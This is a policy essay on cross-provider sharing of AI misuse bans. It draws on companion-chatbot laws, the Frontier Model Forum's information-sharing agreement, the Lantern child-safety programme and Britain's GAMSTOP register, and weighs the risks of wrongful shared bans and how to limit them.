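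The companion-chatbot laws matter more for vulnerable users. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all 12 require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, and require its provider to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to help. Three of the laws are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. A distressed teenager who changes apps in one of these states should therefore keep some protection, even if the new provider knows nothing about them. Most of the laws, however, apply only to chatbots with humanlike features that sustain a relationship over time, while those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Every law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots used for business purposes.

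On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) explains that from January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the service's systemic risks, submit to annual independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The designation rests on ChatGPT's web search, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. That question is unsettled, and it matters because most of the misuse in OpenAI's threat reports involved writing and programming, not web search.

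Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the designation makes it more plausible that the Commission will name OpenAI a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. OpenAI could then have both stricter safety duties for ChatGPT and stronger duties to let users take their data elsewhere.

### What the size thresholds leave out

Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model, removes its refusals and sells access through an app with 200,000 users and $5 million in annual revenue. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose nothing on it, because it trained no frontier model and its revenue is a hundredth of the threshold. It is far too small for the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the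 original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. If the start-up sold AI companions, some state laws would require it to respond when users talk of suicide, but nothing in the table would require it to refuse to write phishing emails.

This gap matters more for fraud and for making fake nudes from people's photographs, which can already be done with cheap models, than for the newest capabilities, since few small companies can afford to train a leading model.

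Lowering every threshold would be expensive for small companies, since a company with five employees can't run an investigations team or pay for annual audits. A short list of bans that applied to companies of any size would cost small ones less. For example, a law could require any service that edits photographs to block requests to undress real people, without requiring it to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes.

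### How AI companies warn each other

A provider that discovers misuse can tell its competitors what to look for. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that lets members share information about weaknesses in models, such as ways to get past their safeguards; attempts to break into or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. According to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members had already exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

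If OpenAI tells Google about a jailbreak, Google can block it for everyone without learning who used it at OpenAI. The agreement also allows members to share information about "potential threat actors", so they could presumably warn each other about a known hacking group. It would be less suited to sharing information about an ordinary fraudster who wrote scam messages without attacking the model itself.

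The agreement's main weakness is its limited membership. Even if six cautious companies fix a jailbreak, a seventh can leave it open. The Frontier Model Forum planned to try sharing information with other frontier companies, but a provider that attracts customers by having few safeguards has little reason to join. Members may also be reluctant to share because they fear legal liability or helping a rival. The Forum warns that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report to the government.

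### What Lantern does for child safety

The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation, runs a programme called Lantern that comes closer to letting a ban follow a person. The group's members created it in 2023 because offenders often meet a child on one platform and continue the abuse on another.

When a Lantern member finds abuse, its staff review the case by hand and can then upload a "signal", such as a web address, a username or a hash, which is a digital fingerprint of an image. Other members search their own services for a match. They must investigate any match themselves and may act only if they find a violation of their own rules. Lantern doesn't close accounts automatically.

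The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a case in which a warning from one company helped another enforce a ban that a user had evaded. Meta found a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into making sexual images. It reported the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and shared Discord usernames and web addresses through Lantern. The gaming platform Roblox used them to find other accounts linked to a user it had already banned for child exploitation content.

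By the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 members, including three financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals that year, but only 6,941 (0.7%) contained account information. Members reported acting against at least 31,504 accounts as a result, far fewer than the 102,082 reported in the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. However, members report results voluntarily and have been changing how they count them, so the fall may not mean Lantern became less effective.

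AI providers have participated little in Lantern so far. Social media companies shared all 5,641 of its AI-related signals in 2025, most commonly links to apps that undress people in pictures. In 2026, the Tech Coalition planned to recruit companies that offer AI services and to set up a working group for them.

Chatbot providers may find it harder to match abuse across services. An image keeps the same fingerprint when someone posts it on a second platform, but a fraudster can word every request differently. Providers would therefore rely more on account details, which are more sensitive than image fingerprints and easy to change.

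### What privacy and competition law allow

Under the GDPR, a company needs a lawful reason to share information about an identifiable person and may share only what is necessary for it. The regulation also restricts who may handle data about criminal offences and protects people from important decisions made entirely by machine. A provider could probably justify sharing carefully checked evidence of child abuse, but it would struggle to justify sharing a list of everyone who had asked for an erotic story.

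Competition law is another risk, because rival companies that agree not to serve someone may be taking part in an illegal boycott. Sharing technical information about an attack is much safer. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Lantern's requirement that each company make its own decision also reduces the risk, because members exchange evidence without agreeing on whom to exclude.

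That independence could be hard to preserve. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, warned that laws could pressure members to act on every signal they receive. A company that ignored a warning before a crime might look negligent, even if the evidence had been weak. Some members might then act on signals automatically, and others might participate less in the programme.

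### Checking people before they get access

A provider can also withhold a dangerous capability until a person shows they should have it. The provider then doesn't need to know about every ban at other providers, because new users start without access to that capability.

This idea is older than ChatGPT. OpenAI initially required approval to use GPT-3, its 2020 language model. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) used that arrangement as an early example of giving people a tool without giving them the means to copy or alter it. Shevlane distinguished controls built into a model from rules about who may use it and for what, and drew a comparison with laboratories that make DNA to order, which screen requests to avoid supplying material for a biological weapon.

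OpenAI's and Anthropic's vetted programmes for cybersecurity now apply this approach to some of the companies' most sensitive capabilities. These programmes burden few people, because almost nobody needs a model to write a working exploit. An identity check for every chatbot user would be a far greater burden. People without the right documents would lose access, and those with a private medical or legal question might prefer not to ask it under their own name.

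An independent body could vet a researcher once and issue a credential that several providers accepted, so that honest researchers wouldn't have to be vetted again by each one. If a researcher misused the credential, the body could withdraw it. The researcher would then lose access to restricted capabilities at all of those providers but could still use ordinary chatbots.

Identity checks don't keep out someone with a clean record or a stolen identity, but they make it more expensive to open many accounts. If a usable false identity cost $50, the 3,500 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba would have cost $175,000. That would deter most petty criminals but perhaps not a large company. If another provider sells the same capability without a check, someone intent on misuse can go there instead.

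### What gateways and resellers would have to enforce

Model gateways could let their own customers bypass these checks by giving them access to a restricted model. OpenAI can refuse to approve a gateway, which gives it some power over how gateways behave. SB 53 imposes duties on companies that train models, so it doesn't cover a gateway that trains none.

To stop a restricted capability from leaking, a gateway would have to run the same checks on its customers as the provider does. It would have to send the provider a fixed code for each customer, so the provider could notice repeated misuse without learning the person's name. If the provider banned a code, the gateway would need to stop that customer from returning under a new one. It would also have to turn off automatic fallback for requests that a safety filter had blocked.

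A permanent code would let a provider build a profile of an ordinary customer's activity, and turning off fallback would interrupt the customer's work when a filter made a mistake. Gateways could limit these problems by applying the strictest rules only to restricted models. Illegal resellers would not follow any of these rules, so providers would still have to find and close their accounts.

### How GAMSTOP follows gamblers

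Britain already has a protection that follows people across companies. GAMSTOP is a free register for people who want to stop gambling online. A person signs up once, for between six months and five years, and every licensed online gambling company must refuse them for that time. The companies already have to verify customers' identities, so they can check those details against the register.

Joining the scheme became a licence condition in April 2020, according to an evaluation by Sonnet Advisory & Impact. The regulator, the Gambling Commission (2026), reports that it suspended an operator in May 2025 for not taking part.

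GAMSTOP had 170,000 registered users in December 2020. Gamstop (2026), the organisation that runs the register, reported that 614,738 people had an exclusion in force by July 2026. More than half had chosen the full five years. Registrations in the first half of 2026 were 16% higher than a year earlier, and nearly a third were from under-25s.

Most GAMSTOP users seem to benefit. In an evaluation by the research company Ipsos, 75% of users had stopped gambling online and almost half had stopped gambling altogether, according to SBC News' *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape* (2025). These results are self-reported, and users who relapsed may have been less willing to answer. GAMSTOP also can't account for all of the change, because people who sign up have already decided to change. In the same evaluation, 55% said they had registered to stop gambling online altogether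 (Gamstop, 2024).

Unlicensed gambling websites don't check the GAMSTOP register. Ipsos found that 8% of more than 4,600 GAMSTOP users had gambled on one. If that share held for everyone now excluded, about 49,000 people would have done so. In a survey by the group Deal Me Out, 67% of 100 people who had used unlicensed sites and had experience of gambling addiction said they used the sites to get around GAMSTOP. GAMSTOP disputed that survey because of its small sample.

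Both figures could be right, because they describe different groups. Suppose 1,000 people join GAMSTOP and 80 of them use unlicensed sites. If only 40 other people use those sites, GAMSTOP members make up 67% of the sites' customers, even though 92% of those who joined stayed away. Similarly, most users of a very lax AI provider might have come there after a refusal elsewhere, even if few people who get refusals ever go there.

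Determined gamblers find unlicensed websites easily. The Gambling Commission's *Illegal online gambling* describes Harriet, a 50-year-old with two months left on her exclusion, who searched for sites she could use while on GAMSTOP, the self-exclusion register, and clicked the first results. The sites miscalculated her winnings, made it hard to withdraw money and kept contacting her after she changed her phone number. Some sites advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos", according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025). The register has therefore given unlicensed companies a way to attract the people it protects. An AI company could likewise advertise that it ignores a shared ban list.

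People also use unlicensed sites for reasons other than self-exclusion. The Commission found in bank data that 91% of people who repeatedly paid such sites had also used licensed ones, according to gambling.com's *UKGC Study* (2026), so few of them can have been shut out of the licensed market for the whole period. Another gambling.com article, *Gambling Commission* (2026), reported that wariness of data checks was one of the main reasons people turned to illegal sites. Identity checks at AI companies could have the same effect on people with nothing to hide.

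### Could parental settings work the same way?

The state companion-chatbot laws don't require a parent's settings to carry over from one chatbot to the next. Tobey and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 laws give minors extra protection, generally including tools for parents to manage privacy and screen time. But each provider can build its own tools, and a parent has to know which chatbots the child uses.

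With a shared register, a parent could enter a child's settings once. The provider of a new chatbot would check the register when the child signed up, then apply limits such as quiet hours or a block on sexual role-play. The provider would need only the settings, not the family's reasons for choosing them.

Such a register would be hard to run because chatbot providers know less about their users than gambling companies do. Before these laws, many providers accepted an email address and a stated age, and a teenager can make up both. Only Colorado's and Georgia's laws require providers to make a reasonable effort to estimate users' ages, and Georgia's requires this only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content. Checking every user against a register would require providers to identify adults as well as children.

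Storing the settings on the phone would avoid a central list. A parent would set them up once, and the phone would pass them to each chatbot app. A 2025 California law takes this approach to age by having the operating system send apps the user's age group. The settings wouldn't apply on a friend's laptop, but they would cover the most common situation, a teenager installing another app on the same phone.

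GAMSTOP's success rate probably overstates what parental settings could achieve, because its users chose to be blocked, while a teenager may try to get around a parent's limit. A closer equivalent would be an adult asking every provider to limit their late-night conversations with an AI companion after noticing that these were making them more isolated, but nobody offers a way to do this for chatbots today.

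A voluntary scheme would also need to let people leave. By June 2026, more than 65,000 Australians had joined BetStop, a similar national register, and 25,270 of them had completed their exclusion or cancelled it early, according to ACMA's *BetStop*. For AI, a waiting period before cancellation might be enough to stop someone from removing a protection during a crisis.

GAMSTOP depends on gambling licences. A company that ignores the register can lose the right to operate in Britain, but no general licence exists for chatbots. A law would have to require chatbot providers to check a register or the phone's settings, and to cover small companies too, because a blocked teenager would try those next.

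### The case against shared bans

Sharing a ban across providers is harder to defend when the user didn't choose it. If OpenAI closes someone's ChatGPT account by mistake, they can use Claude or Gemini while they appeal. If all providers automatically enforced each other's bans, the same mistake would exclude them from every chatbot.

Suppose a million honest people each use five providers, and each provider wrongly bans one user in 1,000. About 5,000 people get at least one wrongful ban. Almost all of them keep access to the other four providers if bans aren't shared, but all 5,000 lose access to all five if bans are shared automatically. Losing access would matter more each year as people come to need AI for their jobs and studies.

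Appeals could also become weaker. The second provider would have only a warning from the first, and might not know the evidence for it. The first could reply that the second had made its own decision. The Australian woman whose phone number thieves stole got much the same treatment from her bank and two phone companies. On Lantern, only the company that uploaded a signal can delete it, so a mistaken signal stays until that company corrects it or the signal's retention period ends.

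The largest companies could also misuse a shared list. A provider could add an app maker that competes with its own product. Windsurf's users had alternatives when Anthropic cut off its access, but an app maker on a shared list would lose them. Established companies could charge newcomers a high price to join, then suggest that any company that hadn't joined was unsafe. Governments might press companies to add political opponents. According to BSR, Lantern's members have promised to refuse contributions from governments and to report within 14 days any attempt to gain access.

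A ban shared across providers would give banned users more reason to turn to an open-weight model or a stolen account than a single provider's ban does.

### How to limit the damage

The best protection is for providers to share very little. Few people would object to warnings between providers about child sexual abuse, serious help with biological weapons or proven large-scale fraud. Erotic fiction, political campaigning and essay writing shouldn't be on a shared list, because they are generally legal and providers reasonably disagree about them.

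Companies can also share evidence instead of a verdict, as Lantern's members do. In the example above, suppose each of the other four providers reviewed the case and wrongly repeated the ban 20% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, only about eight of the 5,000 people would lose access to all five providers. If they all relied on the same misleading evidence, the number could be as high as 1,000. Separate reviews therefore protect users much less if every reviewer sees only what the first company chose to send. Reviews also take time, during which a real offender can keep using the other services.

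Entries should expire, but those for worse conduct should last longer. Someone who ran a small scam at 19 shouldn't still be on a list at 40, but a provider might reasonably want to keep a record of an attempt to make a biological weapon for much longer. Old signals also become less useful. The Tech Coalition wants members to concentrate on recent events because companies have often dealt with the older ones already.

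A person on the list should normally be told that they are on it and why, unless telling them would harm a police investigation or a victim. They should be able to appeal to someone who doesn't work for any of the providers and can order all of them to correct the record. American banking is a partial model, because a public authority issues the enforcement order that limits a bank's move, and the bank can contest it. BSR recommended checks on the quality of Lantern's signals, an outside advisory board and eventually third-party audits, which would help catch careless or self-interested entries.

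Any provider that met the privacy and security requirements should be able to join on equal terms, so that large companies couldn't use membership against small ones. Shevlane suggested that developers could leave decisions about access to other organisations, or governments could regulate them. A public body would have less reason than OpenAI or Google to exclude a competitor. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a reason not to let ministers and officials add names themselves.
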